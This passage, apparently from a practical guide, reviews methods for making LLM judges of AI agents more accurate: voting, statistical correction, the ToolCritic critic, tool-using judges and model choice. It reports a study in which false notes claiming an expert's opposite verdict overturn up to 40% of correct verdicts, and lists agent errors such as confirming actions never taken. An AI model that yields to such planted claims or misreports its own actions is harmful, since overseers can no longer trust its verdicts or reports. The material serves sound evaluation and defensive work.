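Voting can still help when judges err in opposite directions. Li combined four judges on the τ-bench conversations, counting a run as successful only if at least three accepted it. The estimated gap between the two agents was then off by 0.5 points in retail and 2.7 in airline, and the combined judges chose the right agent where GPT-6 Sol alone had not. On coding patches, a majority vote of three judges was off by 4.3 points on average, slightly worse than the 3.8 for single judges. Li does not report how many faults the combined judges caught.

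#### Correcting the rate from a small labelled set

Jain and colleagues also corrected the judges' estimates of how many comments were good. They assumed that each judge accepts a fixed share of good comments and a fixed share of wrong ones, as in the Rogan–Gladen correction. They fitted this relation to all 14 judges and 14 comment-writing models at once, estimating 42 unknowns from 196 observed shares. They used the human labels to anchor the result.

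| Method | Error in the estimated share of good comments |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 points |
| Majority | 14.8 points, or 4.8 after repairing unreadable verdicts |
| Four votes to reject | 2.8 points |
| Correction without human labels | 15.8 points |
| Correction with five labelled models | 1.2 points |

Repairing unreadable verdicts improved the majority vote more than any later change to the voting rule could have, so a team should check for unreadable verdicts before adding judges.

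The average error of 1.2 points is less impressive than it looks. Each fit used five of the six labelled models and left one for testing, so the average covers only six errors, the largest of which was 2.8 points. Predicting each model's share from the plain average of the other five would have been off by only 2.3 points on average. The method also assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model, an assumption that failed badly in Li's tests on agents.

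Most importantly for a quality gate, the correction adjusts a percentage but doesn't flag any more comments. The four-vote rule's error is also small partly by luck, because its roughly 310 misses and 250 false alarms nearly cancel out.

### Training a specialised judge

Hamad, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ToolCritic*, trained a judge for agents that use tools in conversation. They began with eight types of error:

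- calling the wrong tool
- calling a tool before the user has supplied the necessary information
- getting a required argument wrong
- omitting, adding or getting wrong an optional argument
- confirming an action without calling the tool
- delaying a call although the agent has everything it needs
- inventing information that a tool should supply
- contradicting what a tool returned

Hamad and colleagues built their training data from correct conversations in a public collection about bookings and similar services, covering 40 tools. Claude 3.5 Sonnet put one error into one turn of each conversation, which then ended at that turn. The model was guided by five to seven handwritten examples per error type. They also gave it a random hint about where to put the error, because otherwise it tended to put errors in early turns. The resulting dataset had 300 faulty conversations of each type and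 2,400 correct ones. They read ten from each type and generated the batch again if more than one was wrong, so up to a tenth of the labels may be wrong. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on part of the data to name the error and explain it.

ToolCritic had a recall of about 90% and a precision of about 80% on planted errors it had not seen. Half of the 720 test conversations were faulty, so those figures imply about 324 catches and 81 wrong flags, or one wrong flag for every nine conversations. If only 5% of conversations were faulty, precision would fall to about 30%. The most common wrong flag was that the agent had delayed a call.

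Errors that agents made unprompted were harder to catch. Hamad and colleagues gave three agents the correct history at each turn and let ToolCritic comment on the proposed reply, after which the agent could revise it once. They then reviewed 100 conversations by hand, with Claude 3 Sonnet as the agent. The published percentages match these counts:

| Outcome | Turns |
|---|---|
| Feedback led the agent to fix an error | 12 |
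| Feedback improved a reply that was already correct | 12 |
| Feedback made no difference | 13 |
| Feedback made a correct reply wrong | 3 |
| ToolCritic missed an error | 5 |

On this count, ToolCritic caught 12 of 17 real errors, or 71%, compared with 90% of planted ones. With so few real errors, the true rate could be well above or below 71%. Only 12 of its 40 interventions fixed an error.

ToolCritic's feedback helped the agents. Claude 3 Sonnet made every necessary tool call correctly and took no wrong actions in 14% of conversations without feedback and 28% with it. When ToolCritic gave only the type of error and no explanation, the figure was 20%. Mistral Large 2 rose from 7% to 11% and Llama 3.1 70B from 5% to 10%, though the Llama results varied too much between two runs to be strong evidence. Asking an agent to review its own reply raised Claude's figure by two percentage points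 and lowered the other two models' figures.

Training can make a small model useful, as the 8B judge in *CompliBench* also showed. But the team has to produce and check the training data, and the judge learns one set of tools. Hamad and colleagues don't claim that ToolCritic works with other tools. A company that changes its booking tools every few months would have to keep retraining the judge.

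### A judge that can look things up

A judge with access to the systems that the agent used can check the evidence itself. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines such a judge by its explicit checks, which may include retrieving a document, inspecting files or querying the state of a system. Zhuge and colleagues introduced the approach in 2024. They tried it on coding agents with 55 development tasks, according to *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025). *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025) reports that it agreed with human experts more closely than ordinary language-model judges did, but also notes doubts about its use beyond code.

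The most direct comparison is in *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), where the same model judged 516 agent runs with and without tools. The agents searched the web, worked with files and databases, or edited office documents. The researchers replayed the file, database and office runs so that the judge could inspect the final state. Scores are F1, which combines precision and recall into one number from 0 to 100.

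| Runs judged | GPT-5 mini: without tools, with tools | DeepSeek-V3.2: without tools, with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | 65.5, 67.3 | 66.3, 72.7 |
| Files | 60.4, 67.5 | 60.3, 72.6 |
| Slides | 45.1, 76.3 | 58.4, 83.1 |
| All seven categories | 59.0, 72.4 | 64.5, 77.3 |

Tools raised the overall F1 score by about 13 points for both models. The gain was smallest on databases, the category closest to a booking system. Shi and colleagues label successful runs as 1, so F1 probably measures how well a judge recognises successes. If so, a judge that passes everything would score 67 on a set where half the runs succeed, which is about what both models scored on databases without tools. The paper doesn't report misses and false alarms separately, though these are what a tester most wants to know.

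More reasoning didn't reliably help these judges. GPT-5 mini scored 72.4 at low reasoning effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high. Allowing more rounds of tool use helped, but it raised the cost per conversation.

Direct access through tools doesn't stop a judge from deferring to someone else's opinion. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) falsely told four judges with tools, in a note, that an expert had reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. In one case the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, then failed the run anyway. On four of the five test sets, false claims of failure overturned more verdicts than false claims of success, so the main effect was more false alarms.

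For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a one-line instruction to ignore earlier verdicts cut the share of correct verdicts that were overturned from 18% to 5%. It also cut the share of wrong verdicts that a note corrected, from 30% to 12%. Requiring the judge to cite evidence for each criterion barely reduced the share of correct verdicts overturned, from 18% to 16%. A team that screens conversations with a cheap judge should therefore keep that judge's verdict out of the second judge's prompt.

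### A stronger model

Changing the judge's model takes one line of configuration and can raise or lower the catch rate. Li gave four judges the same prompt and the same 1,240 τ-bench conversations.

| Judge | Recall | False-alarm rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 43% | 19% | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66% | 42% | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72% | 25% | 0.47 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 93% | 79% | 0.14 |

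Replacing GPT-5 mini with Claude Opus 5.5 would raise recall by 29 points and the false-alarm rate by six, which most teams would accept. GPT-6 Sol would raise recall by 50 points and the false-alarm rate by 60. It would block 79% of successful conversations, which makes it unusable as a gate, even though some of those false alarms were real breaches of procedure.

Im found the same pattern with GPT-5.6 Sol. Without the policy, it caught 5 of the 11 forbidden changes, while GPT-4.1 mini caught none on the standard input. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caught all 11 but marked most of the correct conversations as failures. Without the policy, its agreement with the human labels did not differ significantly from that of the program that compares two facts.

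A newer model can also score lower. In Shi and colleagues' test without tools, GPT-5 scored 61.0 and GPT-5.1 scored 53.5. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1, more than GPT-5 mini with tools but not more than DeepSeek with tools.

There seem to be no published results for GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 or other models from late 2026 on Advani's false successes, Mohammadi's refund desk or Ghafouri's medical records, so it is unknown whether a current model would still miss those errors. A team can use its own cases to test one in an afternoon.

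### One week of work

A team with one week should start with changes that are quick to make and likely to improve both figures, and test each change on the same cases.

1. On Monday, build about 100 pairs of faulty conversations and clean controls, plus some correct lookalikes. Set a third aside. Run the current judge on the rest, save its input, notes and scores, and confirm that a failing score actually reaches the gate.
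2. On Tuesday, write code for amounts, codes, required checks and claims of actions with no matching tool call. Run it on ordinary correct traffic too, and drop any rule that raises many false alarms.
3. On Wednesday, give the judge the uncut tool record and the relevant policy. Repair unreadable verdicts and remove any earlier reviewer's opinion from the prompt.
4. On Thursday, replace the general verdict with separate questions about the faults it still misses, including one about the final message.
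5. On Friday, try two or three stronger models with the new prompt. Choose by recall and false alarms together, at the fault rate of real traffic, then measure the winner on the cases set aside on Monday.

If different models miss different faults, a rule that lets a minority of them reject a conversation is worth trying the following week. Training a judge or giving it access to live systems can wait until the team knows which errors remain.
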